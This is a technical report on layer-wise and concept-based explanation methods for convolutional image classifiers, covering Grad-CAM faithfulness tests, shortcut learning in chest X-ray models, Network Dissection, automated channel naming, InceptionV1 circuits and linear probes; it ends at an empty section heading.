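# Layer-wise and concept-based explanations of convolutional image classifiers

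## Convolutional image classifiers and what a faithful explanation is

A convolutional image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of an image and returns a class label, such as "zebra" or "pneumonia". It passes the pixels through many layers of small numerical filters. Training sets the filters' values through many small adjustments, each bringing the network's outputs a little closer to the labels that people have given to a large collection of images. The trained classifier is often accurate, but it consists of millions of numbers, and reading them does not reveal why it classified a particular photograph as a zebra.

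Several methods explain a classifier's outputs by examining its layers. Some produce a heatmap (or saliency map), an overlay that marks the image regions credited with the prediction. Others use concepts, which are properties that people can recognise in images, such as stripes, a wheel or a ruler beside a mole. This report covers convolutional networks. Many newer image models are transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how strongly each patch should draw on the others. The report includes results on transformers only where they test a method also used on convolutional networks.

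### From pixels to a class score

A filter is a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3. The network lays it over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it, adds up the products, and moves on to the next patch. Suppose a 2 by 2 filter has −1 in both left cells and 1 in both right cells. On a patch with dark pixels (0.1) on the left and bright pixels (0.9) on the right, the sum is 1.6. On an evenly grey patch it is 0, and with the dark and bright sides swapped it is −1.6. The filter therefore responds most strongly to vertical edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right. Its sums across the whole image form a new grid called a channel, or a unit in some papers. Each number in the channel is an activation. A 3 by 3 filter on a 28 by 28 image yields a channel of 26 by 26 activations.

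Two operations usually follow. The first is a nonlinearity, most often the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without a nonlinearity, a stack of filters would reduce to a single weighted sum, and extra layers would add nothing. The second, pooling, shrinks the grid. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small block, so the network retains the presence of an edge but loses its exact position.

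The filters of the next layer run over all the channels of the previous layer, so they respond to combinations of those channels' activations. Each of their own activations also depends on a larger patch of the original image. After many layers, a channel may respond to something like fur or a wheel. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) divide a classifier into a backbone, which turns the image into features, and a head, which turns the features into a class. They find that most work on explanation concerns the head and the topmost layers of the backbone, where activations are more likely to mean something to a person.

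*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) used the simplest common head for its heatmap method, class activation mapping. This head averages each channel of the last convolutional layer over the grid (global average pooling). For each class, it multiplies the averages by that class's learned weights and adds the results to get the class's logit, a raw score that can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these exponentials over all classes.

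### A toy final layer

The arithmetic is easier to follow on a toy head small enough to check by hand, with three channels on a 2 by 2 grid and two classes. The networks of Zhou and colleagues had 1,000 classes, and their last convolutional layer had 1,024 channels on grids of up to 14 by 14.

| Channel | Top row | Bottom row | Average | Zebra weight | Horse weight | Adds to zebra logit | Adds to horse logit |
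|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 4, 0 | 2, 0 | 1.5 | 2 | −1 | 3 | −1.5 |
| Legs | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Grass | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Logit | | | | | | 5 | 1.5 |

In this image the stripes are on the left, the legs along the bottom and the grass on the right. The zebra logit is 5 and the horse logit is 1.5, so softmax gives zebra a probability of about 97 percent. (Zhou and colleagues pool by summing over the grid, while the toy layer averages. With four cells, the sum is four times the average, so dividing the weights by four gives the same logits.) The channels are named here for convenience. In a real network a channel has only an index, and whether it deserves a name is disputed.

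Even for this layer, "why zebra?" is more than one question. Grass adds 1 to the zebra logit, so an explanation of that logit has to attribute a fifth of the total to grass. But grass also adds 1 to the horse logit, so setting the grass channel to zero lowers both logits by 1, leaving the gap between them at 3.5 and the probability of zebra unchanged. Legs add 1 to the zebra logit but 2 to the horse logit, so deleting them raises the probability of zebra to about 99 percent. Only deleting the stripes changes the label to horse, because it lowers the zebra logit to 2 and raises the horse logit to 3.

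Many of the methods rely on gradients, which measure how fast an output changes with small changes in each number that feeds into it. Raising the top-left stripes activation from 4 to 5 raises the channel's average from 1.5 to 1.75 and the zebra logit from 5 to 5.5. The gradient of the zebra logit with respect to that activation is 0.5, which is the weight of 2 divided by the four cells. It is also 0.5 for every other cell of the stripes channel, including the two on the right, which have zero activation and contribute nothing to the present score. Because the gradient measures sensitivity rather than contribution, some methods multiply it by the activation to get the contribution, which for the top-left cell is 0.5 times 4, or 2.

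Training takes gradients with respect to the weights, whereas explanation methods hold the weights fixed and take gradients with respect to activations or pixels. According to *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), the earliest heatmaps of this kind were made by propagating the gradient of the class score back to each pixel. They took little computation and required no change to the network, but they tended to be noisy and hard to read.

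### Right for the wrong reason

A classifier can be accurate without working as its makers intend. In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained convolutional classifiers in the same way. Their 112,120 negative images came from one American hospital, and their 408 positive images came from figures in scientific articles and from websites, so any systematic difference between the two sources predicted the label perfectly. The classifiers did very well on held-out images from the same collection but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from elsewhere.

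The heatmaps often marked the lungs, but they also marked the laterality markers, small tokens that show which side of the body is which. The style of these markers differed between the sources. DeGrave and colleagues swapped markers between positive and negative images. A marker typical of the positive source raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered them. Both effects were larger than those of swapping random patches of the same size. The marker was a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the intended evidence. In another well-known case, a horse classifier relied on a source tag in its photographs.

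The test on outside X-rays had already exposed the problem, but DeGrave and colleagues point out that such a test can miss shortcuts present in both sets of images, which is a reason to look inside the classifier as well. In both of their collections, technicians positioned patients differently in positive and negative images, so a classifier could exploit positioning and still pass part of an external test. The problem is not confined to COVID-19. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks on whole chest X-rays for five conditions. For every condition, the networks did better on images with the lungs blacked out than on images that showed only the lungs. A radiology resident who examined images with the lungs, or the box around them, removed found 2 of the 35 instances of disease.

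### Faithfulness and plausibility

The heatmaps on the laterality markers were useful because they looked wrong to anyone with medical training. An explanation has to be able to look wrong when the classifier is wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gave the field its usual terms for this, which were written for language models but apply unchanged to image classifiers. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computes, and plausibility is the degree to which it convinces a person. An explanation can have either one without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a reason, and assumes the model based its prediction on that reason.

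An experiment with heatmaps shows how this can happen in a convolutional network. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) modified VGG16, a standard architecture, so that the bottom of the image could not affect the output. They fixed at zero all the weights that connect the lower 9 of the 14 rows in the last convolutional grid to the rest of the network. Because filters overlap, the upper 5 rows still receive a little information from the part of the image beneath the lower 9, but the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, 24 percent of its area, have no influence. After training, the network still put the correct class among its top five guesses 87.0 percent of the time, compared with 90.4 percent for an unmodified version.

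They then made two sets of 100 images, each image showing two animals of the same species, one above the other, with the lower one in the dead zone. Grad-CAM, the most popular heatmap method for convolutional networks, highlighted the lower animal too. The ratio of the map's magnitude inside the dead zone to its overall magnitude averaged 22.7 percent on one set and 21.6 percent on the other. A faithful map would score zero. A viewer could not detect the error from the picture, because the wrongly highlighted animal belongs to the predicted species.

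Suppose the toy layer's head averaged only the top row of the stripes channel. The activation of 2 at the bottom left could then affect neither logit. Grad-CAM would still highlight it, because it computes one weight for the whole channel and applies it to every cell. A variant, HiResCAM, weights each cell separately, and it scored zero in the dead zone. However, it left 61 percent of the image blank when only 24 percent was dead.

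A heatmap can also highlight the right region and still mislead the reader. In photographs of the retina, doctors diagnose glaucoma partly by comparing the size of the cup inside the optic disc with the disc as a whole. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease. Sourget and colleagues found that heatmaps for their glaucoma classifier marked the disc. They had also trained a model on images that showed only the disc. When they slightly enlarged the visible area in images of one diagnosis but not the other, the model's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one) rose from 0.78 to 1.0, which showed that it could separate the diagnoses by size alone. A heatmap that marks the disc therefore can't show whether a classifier compares the cup with the disc or uses only the disc's size.

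Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They give the same warning about studies that measure whether explanations help people perform a task. A system could highlight random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would do better at the task, even though every explanation was false.

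The alternative is to test the explanation against the classifier, usually by changing what the explanation marks as important and watching the output. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) did this for a breast MRI classifier in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. The classifier is a transformer rather than a convolutional network, but the methods they tested included Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. In a malignant case, both methods marked the lesion. The researchers then removed patches in the order each heatmap ranked them and tracked the classifier's confidence. A lower average confidence meant a more faithful map. The average was 0.512 for removal in random order, 0.417 for HiResCAM and 0.336 for Grad-CAM. A clinician might therefore accept both maps equally, even though Grad-CAM's was considerably more faithful by this measure.

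Those figures come from a procedure that removed the patches from the transformer's computation. When Poolpol and colleagues painted the patches extreme black instead, the test barely distinguished the methods from each other or from random order. Every method scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and random order scored 0.355. The likely reason is that a blacked-out scan resembles nothing in the training data, so the model's confidence collapses whichever patches are blacked out.

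*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows a deeper difficulty that better technique would not remove: standard criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Sufficiency measures whether the marked evidence alone preserves the prediction, and comprehensiveness measures whether the prediction fails when that evidence is removed. Suppose a classifier outputs "zebra" when it detects both stripes and legs, or both a mane and a tail, and an image contains all four. The explanation "stripes and legs" is the best possible by sufficiency, because those two features alone yield "zebra", but the worst by comprehensiveness, because the mane and tail still yield "zebra" after the stripes and legs are deleted. The explanation "stripes and mane" gets the opposite result, because those two features alone do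 not yield "zebra", but deleting them breaks both pairs.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "accurately reflects the model's behaviour" is an incomplete specification. A complete one also states what the explanation claims, which changes to the input bear on that claim, and how to combine the results, and it justifies those choices by how the explanation will be used. That seems right, and it fits an earlier argument by Jacovi and Goldberg that any explanation simpler than the network leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which classifiers and on which images. Still, a heatmap that marks pixels with no influence on the output is unfaithful under any reasonable criterion.

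### Five views of where the explanation lies

Researchers disagree about which of a network's numbers an explanation should describe. They also use "concept" in several senses. In *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) list four: attributes that people define in advance, clusters that an algorithm finds in the activations, prototypes taken from training images, and phrases from a written description of the class. Five views of explanation have developed around these numbers and concepts.

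The simplest view is that individual channels represent concepts. Network Dissection, for instance, takes the places where a channel responds most strongly and compares them with regions that people have labelled "head" or "grass".

Another view is that a concept is a direction in a layer's activation space, a weighted combination of many channels. To find the direction for stripes, for example, one trains a linear classifier to separate the layer's activations on striped images from those on other images. The direction the classifier learns is called a concept activation vector.

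Both approaches need someone to name the concepts first. Discovery methods instead use an algorithm to find recurring patterns in the activations, either by clustering or with a sparse autoencoder (a network that represents activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary). People then try to name the patterns.

Another group of methods, which includes Grad-CAM, traces the class score back through the layers to the parts of the image that produced it.

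All four of these are post hoc, meaning they explain an already trained classifier. The remaining view is that one should build the explanation into the classifier. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first predicts named concepts from the image and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs the same testing as any other, so in their view this design does not by itself establish that the model is faithful.

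Experiments can address the questions behind these disagreements. If one channel responds to stripes in some images and to fences or car grilles in others, its label is misleading and the case for directions is stronger. However, *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) points out that researchers train the small classifier used to find a direction separately from the network, so it may pick up a correlate of the concept that the network never uses. Researchers can test discovered concepts by measuring how much of the classifier's output can be recomputed from them, since a tidy set of patterns may leave out much of what determines the class. Heatmaps need to mark what the classifier relied on, and the dead-zone experiment gives reason to doubt that at least one popular method does this. For every view, including the built-in one, researchers still need to test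 whether the explanation helps a person predict what the classifier will do next or correct it when it goes wrong.

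## The view that single channels represent concepts

### The case for reading a network channel by channel

Channels are already distinct units in a network's arithmetic, because each has its own filter and the ReLU acts on each activation separately. If training also gives each channel its own meaning, people can explain a classifier by naming its channels and reading the weights that connect them. The fullest arguments for this view come from two groups, one around David Bau, Bolei Zhou and Antonio Torralba at MIT and the other around Chris Olah, then at OpenAI.

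The MIT group's best evidence is that scene classifiers contain object detectors even though they were not trained to detect objects. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "runway" and "hangar". No training label was "airplane", and photographs of hangars do not always contain one. Yet channel 150 of the last convolutional layer responded to airplanes. The researchers then used this channel alone to detect airplanes in ImageNet, a collection of object photographs not used to train the network. They counted an airplane as present if the channel's highest activation exceeded 23.4. This rule had a balanced accuracy of 85.6 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

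The channel presumably emerged because airplanes help to identify a runway. Bau and Torralba's group concludes that a network recognises a scene by breaking the task into simpler problems, and that researchers can learn how it organises its knowledge by observing its channels and changing their activations. A heatmap can show where the evidence is in an image, and a channel's name also identifies what that evidence is.

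Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) argue in *Network Dissection* that "learning converges to a special basis that aligns explanatory factors with individual units". They report that randomly rotating a layer's axes, which replaces each channel with a mixture of all of them, cut the number of recognisable concepts by 80 percent. They offer this as evidence against a rival explanation for such finds, that meaningful patterns are so common in a layer that almost any mixture of channels would reveal one, in which case single channels would deserve no special attention.

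Olah's group makes a more ambitious case. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) compare their work to early microscopy and say that thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons (their word for channels) have convinced them that the typical neuron is understandable. In the slides of *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah likens a trained network to a computer program whose variable definitions are missing. To recover the program, one first works out what every neuron detects and then reads the weights between neurons.

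### Finding what excites a channel

The simplest way to investigate what a channel represents is to run a large collection of images through the network and look at the ones that activate the channel most strongly. If they all show dogs' heads, "dog head" is a reasonable first guess. Because the images are real, ranking the whole collection by activation also shows what activates the channel moderately. But real images contain many things. If every dog in the collection stands on grass, the ranking cannot show whether the channel responds to the dog or to the grass.

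Activation maximisation, which Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009, instead generates an image that strongly activates the channel. It starts from random noise and uses gradients to change the pixels, while the network's weights stay fixed. For the 2 by 2 edge filter from the previous section, with −1 in both left cells and 1 in both right cells, the gradient of the response with respect to each pixel is the weight on that pixel. Starting from an evenly grey patch of 0.5, one step of size 0.1 darkens the left pixels to 0.4 and brightens the right ones to 0.6, which raises the response from 0 to 0.4. Further steps end at the edge the filter detects, with black on the left, white on the right and a response of 2. In a deep layer the gradient depends on the current image, so the program has to recompute it at every step.

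In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) list what an image can be optimised to maximise: a single activation at one position, a whole channel, a whole layer, or a class. For classes, they found that maximising the logit gave better images than maximising the probability. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to suppress the other classes, which adds nothing recognisable to the image.

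Without further constraints, however, the method mostly produces fine-grained noise that strongly activates the channel and resembles nothing in a photograph. Practitioners therefore add a regulariser, a term or procedure that favours natural-looking images. In its simplest form, the program maximises *A*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*), where *A*(*x*) is the channel's average activation on image *x*, *R*(*x*) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and *λ* sets the penalty's weight. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert distinguish three families:

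- Frequency penalties discourage abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image slightly at each step. They remove noise, but they also weaken real edges.
- Transformation robustness shifts, rotates or rescales the image a little at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive such changes can build up.
- Learned priors restrict the search to images that a separate generative model considers realistic. These give the most photographic results, but it may be unclear which details come from the classifier and which from the generative model.

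Much of the early progress came from better regularisers. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues combined several new ones to get clearer pictures in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015). They released them with a tool that displays a network's activations live in response to webcam video.

A clear image may show only one of the things that activate a channel. For one channel of GoogLeNet, optimising a single image produced something like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimised several images together, adding a reward for differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the channel responds mostly to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the channel most strongly were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon with a texture and colour close to dog fur.

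### Network Dissection

Looking at pictures is slow, and two people may describe the same channel differently. Network Dissection replaces the viewer with a score. It relies on Broden, a collection of images in which people have labelled most things down to the pixel, covering 1,197 concepts from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Bau, Zhou and colleagues apply the same procedure to every channel:

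1. Run all the images through the network and set a threshold that only 0.5 percent of the channel's activations exceed.
2. Enlarge the channel's grid to the size of the labelled image, filling in the values between grid points by interpolation.
3. Mark every pixel where the enlarged grid reaches the threshold. The marked pixels form the channel's mask.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that lie in both the mask and the labelled region, and divide by the number that lie in either. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).
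5. Name the channel after its highest-scoring concept, provided the score exceeds 0.04.

Suppose a channel's mask covers 50 pixels of an image, the region labelled "lamp" covers 40, and the two share 20. Together they cover 50 + 40 − 20 = 70 pixels, so the IoU is 20/70, or about 0.29. The method adds up both counts over all relevant images before dividing, so if the channel also marks 30 pixels in a second image that contains other objects but no lamp, the score falls to 20/100, or 0.2.

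A score of 0.29 is excellent for this method. The example channels on Bau and colleagues' project page range from 0.058 to 0.293, and the airplane channel scored 0.09. The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. Two masks of 50 pixels each pass if they share just 4 pixels, since 4/96 is 0.042. But low scores are partly a result of the procedure. The mask covers only about 0.5 percent of the pixels, so a concept that covers 5 percent could score at most about 0.1, even if the whole mask lay inside it. The score therefore measures how well a channel's strongest responses outline a concept, and a channel that responds only to that concept can still get a modest score. Bau, Zhou and colleagues report that moving the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

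The 2020 study of VGG-16 replaced human labels with the output of a segmentation model (a network that labels each pixel), raised the share of activations above the threshold to 1 percent and tested 1,825 concepts. The 512 channels of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the channels matched 28 kinds of object, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. The number of parts matched was highest in that earlier layer and the number of objects was highest in the last one, as one would expect if the network assembles objects from parts. The reference labels were rough, however, since the segmentation model's average IoU on objects was only 23.4 percent.

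AlexNet, a smaller network, shows the full progression. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), people looked at the image patches that most activated each AlexNet channel and wrote a short phrase for the channel. Other people then judged whether the phrase fitted. The table gives the number of channels whose phrases were judged to fit.

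| Layer | Channels | With a valid description | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

Colours and textures account for 55 of the 57 describable channels in the first layer, while objects account for 114 of the 194 in the fifth. People accepted no description for about a quarter of the fifth layer's channels. Among the describable channels, raters approved 71 percent of Network Dissection's automatic names in the fifth layer, but only 37 percent in the first.

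The number of distinct concepts in the last convolutional layer also depends on the network. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found the most in ResNet, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and more in networks trained on scenes than on single objects. Tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels produced many more, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few. Training also affects which concepts appear. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs, which never received colour as input, developed almost no colour detectors. When the researchers retrained an object classifier on scenes, a channel that had responded to white dogs came to respond to waterfalls. This fits the idea that channels learn whatever concepts the task requires, but names for one network's channels will not carry over to a retrained copy.

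### From fixed labels to free descriptions

Network Dissection gives each channel a single label from a fixed list. In 2020 Mu and Andreas relaxed the single-label limit with compositional explanations, which join labels with "and", "or" and "not" and search for the formula with the highest IoU. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as an extension of Network Dissection to combinations of concepts. Suppose that in the earlier example the image also contains candles, which cover another 20 pixels, 15 of them inside the channel's mask. "Lamp" scores 20/70 and "candle" 15/55, both below 0.3. "Lamp or candle" covers 60 pixels, 35 of them inside the mask, and scores 35/75, or 0.47. The channel may detect light sources, a concept missing from the list.

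A long enough formula can also fit a channel that responds to several unrelated things, so a higher score does not show that the channel has one meaning. The formulas are still built from existing labels, but *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) extends the approach to an open vocabulary.

MILAN, by Hernandez and colleagues, describes channels without a fixed list of concepts. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) explain that MILAN trains a captioning model on a purpose-made set of human descriptions, then uses it to write a free-form phrase for each new channel. They find that these phrases are often too specific and miss the broader concept.

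CLIP-Dissect, by Oikarinen and Weng, labels a channel with the word that best matches the images that activate it strongly. It measures the match with CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, which can score how well any text fits any image. The method needs neither pixel labels nor human descriptions of channels. Changing the vocabulary only requires a new list of words, such as the 3,000 common English words used in several comparisons.

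Describe-and-Dissect, by Bai and colleagues, uses other models to name a channel. An image-to-text model describes the cropped parts of images that activate the channel most, a language model condenses these descriptions into candidate names, and an image generator produces pictures of the candidates. The names can be more elaborate than a dictionary word. Zaigrajew and colleagues suspect that the cropping harms the method, because a small patch can be hard to identify out of context, which leads to vague names such as "various perched creatures".

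### Proposing a name and testing it on new images

A name based on the images that most strongly activate a channel is a hypothesis about what the channel responds to. Two methods from 2026 test that hypothesis by generating new images of the named concept and feeding them to the classifier.

SIEVE, a method by Ji and colleagues, first discards channels that respond similarly to all images, which it finds by comparing the 99th percentile of a channel's activations with the median. For each remaining channel, it takes the 20 images with the highest activations, crops them to the active region and clusters the crops, since a channel may respond to more than one thing. It uses CLIP to propose two names for each cluster and an image generator to produce pictures of each name. It then measures the activation rate, which is the share of these pictures that push the channel into the top 1 percent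 of its activations on real photographs. For one channel of ResNet-18, "curly dense coat" and "small round beards" both looked plausible from the top images, but the first had an activation rate of 98 percent and the second 26 percent.

On ResNet-50, SIEVE's names achieved an average activation rate of 86 percent, compared with 58 percent for CLIP-Dissect, 51 percent for Describe-and-Dissect, 46 percent for MILAN and 45 percent for Network Dissection. Part of this lead comes from SIEVE's verification step, which drops names with below-average rates and then recomputes the average. Without that step, the figure was 73 percent. In the output layer, each output stands for a known class, so the names can be compared with the true class names. With the same word list, the average similarity was 0.791 for SIEVE and 0.787 for CLIP-Dissect. This suggests that SIEVE gains more from discarding weak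 names and ill-defined channels than from finding better names, which is still useful for many purposes because it avoids giving channels misleading names.

LINE, a method by Zaigrajew and colleagues, names a channel by repeatedly proposing and testing concepts. It starts with a scored list of ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the channel strongly and five chosen at random. A language model uses the list to propose a new concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the channel's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three best concepts, and the highest-scoring candidate becomes the channel's name. For one channel, early candidates included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the final name was "weightlifting". Across the networks tested, the final name came from the language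 model rather than the initial vocabulary for about a quarter of channels.

The table gives the results for convolutional networks in CoSy, a benchmark for channel names. The score is an AUC, the chance that a generated image of the named concept activates the channel more than a control image does. INVERT is another method that combines concepts with logical operators.

| Network and training data | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
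|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

LINE and the benchmark use the same image generator, which could favour LINE. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its scores fell but stayed above those of competing methods. They also tested the names on real images. A separate image-text model rated how well each image matched the channel's name, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the channel's activations. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, LINE had the highest average correlation, but it was only 0.08. On both networks trained on Places365, Describe-and-Dissect did better than LINE. Inaccurate ratings may partly explain the low correlations, but the contrast with AUCs above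 0.9 is large. A name can identify images that strongly activate a channel without explaining most of the channel's behaviour.

Both methods also depend on an image generator that can produce images of the concept. The generator reproduced overhead views poorly, and SIEVE's activation rate was 75 percent on a classifier of satellite images, compared with 84 percent on ordinary scenes. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect the same difficulty with medical images. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses contrasting examples to name ResNet channels more precisely. Its tests include skin-lesion photographs, for which it uses a version of CLIP made for that domain.

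### Circuits in InceptionV1

Naming the concepts a network detects doesn't explain how it detects them. Olah's group tried to explain this for InceptionV1, the 2014 ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet. They call a set of neurons and the weights that connect them a circuit, and claim that people can understand circuits as rigorously as single neurons. They also conjecture that similar neurons and circuits form in different networks, but offer only anecdotal evidence, such as curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet. *Zoom In* presents both claims as speculative.

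In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) sorted all 1,056 neurons in the network's first five layers into families, such as detectors of lines, colour contrasts, fur and object boundaries. They caution that some families are only categories of convenience, and that they spent only a few minutes on many of the neurons.

Their most closely studied family detects curves. Each member responds to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together the members cover all orientations. Rotating an image that activates one member weakens that member's response and strengthens the next one's. *Curve Detectors* notes that curves are a modest step beyond edges, which nearly everyone agrees networks detect. Curves are also easy to draw artificially, and the detectors are close enough to the pixels for researchers to trace every connection.

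In this circuit, an earlier layer contains cruder curve detectors, which respond to short curved segments. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each of these to each full curve detector. When the two have the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along a curve, with small or negative weights around them. The full detector therefore responds most strongly when short segments line up, each tangent to the larger curve at its own position. When the orientations are opposite, the weights along the curve are negative, so a curve bending the wrong way suppresses the response. The same arrangement recurs for every orientation, rotated to match. In the next layer, neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from the curve detectors.

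Olah and colleagues write of such cases that "you can literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights". If so, anyone who has the right algorithm should be able to write the weights without training. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits*, setting the weights of a small network by hand. Its curve neurons responded to artificial curves much as InceptionV1's do, across a range of radii and orientations. This is much stronger evidence than a name that matches what a neuron responds to, because it also accounts for how the response arises. However, it covers only one family of neurons in the early layers, and the trained circuit also contains many smaller weights whose role the researchers do not understand.

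Higher in the network, the researchers traced a circuit for dogs' heads through four layers. Two mirrored pathways detect left-facing and right-facing heads, and each inhibits the other. A later neuron combines them and responds to a head facing either way. The separate pathways surprised the researchers because a simpler detector for eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement could have worked.

The programme requires neurons with clear meanings, but some neurons have several meanings. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the weight between them represents 25 possible connections that nobody can consider separately. They accept that a combination of neurons may be a better unit of analysis than a single neuron in such cases.

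## The view that concepts are directions in a layer

### The case for directions

A neuron that responds to both cats and cars is a problem only for explanations that take one neuron at a time. Another approach treats a layer's activations for an image as a point in a space with one axis per channel. A concept can then be a direction in that space, so that more of the concept raises some activations and lowers others in fixed proportions. A concept that has its own channel is a direction along one axis, so this view covers it too.

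The network's arithmetic gives some support to this view. The toy head already uses a direction for zebra, given by its weights of 2, 1 and 0.5, and the filters in deeper layers combine channels in the same way. The next layer can therefore respond to a concept spread across forty channels as directly as to one confined to a single channel.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, also argue for directions on practical grounds. Naming channels identifies only the concepts that happen to have a channel, and these may not include the one a user cares about. With directions, the user chooses the concept. A dermatologist who suspects that a classifier relies on rulers can collect pictures of rulers and look for the matching direction. The pictures need not come from the training data, nobody has to label pixels, and the classifier doesn't have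 to be changed. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures from an image search engine. The result also applies to a whole class, whereas a heatmap explains a single image.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is the simplest way to find out what a layer's directions can reveal. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced probes as a general tool. For a layer with activations *h*, the probe computes softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *W* has one row of weights per class and *b* has one number per class. Training adjusts only *W* and *b*, not the network's weights. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. They trained theirs to predict the network's own classes, but noted that any other label would also work.

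They fitted probes throughout a trained ResNet-50, first pooling each channel over its grid to limit the number of inputs. The table shows the share of validation images that probes at selected points misclassified. With 1,000 classes, random guessing would misclassify 99.9 percent.

| Position of probe | Channels | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Input pixels | 3 | 99% |
| Block 1 | 256 | 94% |
| Block 3 | 256 | 88% |
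| Block 4 | 512 | 87% |
| Block 7 | 512 | 76% |
| Block 8 | 1,024 | 77% |
| Block 13 | 1,024 | 51% |
| Block 14 | 2,048 | 41% |
| Block 16 | 2,048 | 31% |

The error falls at every block except the eighth, where it rises by one point. Later probes use more channels, which may explain part of the improvement. But blocks 8 to 13 all have 1,024 channels, and the error still falls from 77 to 51 percent between them.

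A linear classifier can do better at later layers, even though no layer can contain more information about the image than the layer before it, because the layers change the form of the information. The pixels already determine whether a photograph shows a lion, but no weighted sum of pixels reveals it. The layers gradually rearrange the information until a weighted sum can. The training objective directly requires this only of the last layer, and Alain and Bengio were surprised that the intermediate layers improved so regularly.

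However, probe accuracy is easy to overinterpret. Alain and Bengio also fitted probes to a small handwritten-digit network before training it, when its filters were still random. The probes' error still fell from 8 percent to 2 percent across the layers. A label can therefore become easier to read without the network having learned anything about it. Even in a trained network, a successful probe shows that the information is available at that layer, but not whether later layers use it.

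### From example images to a score

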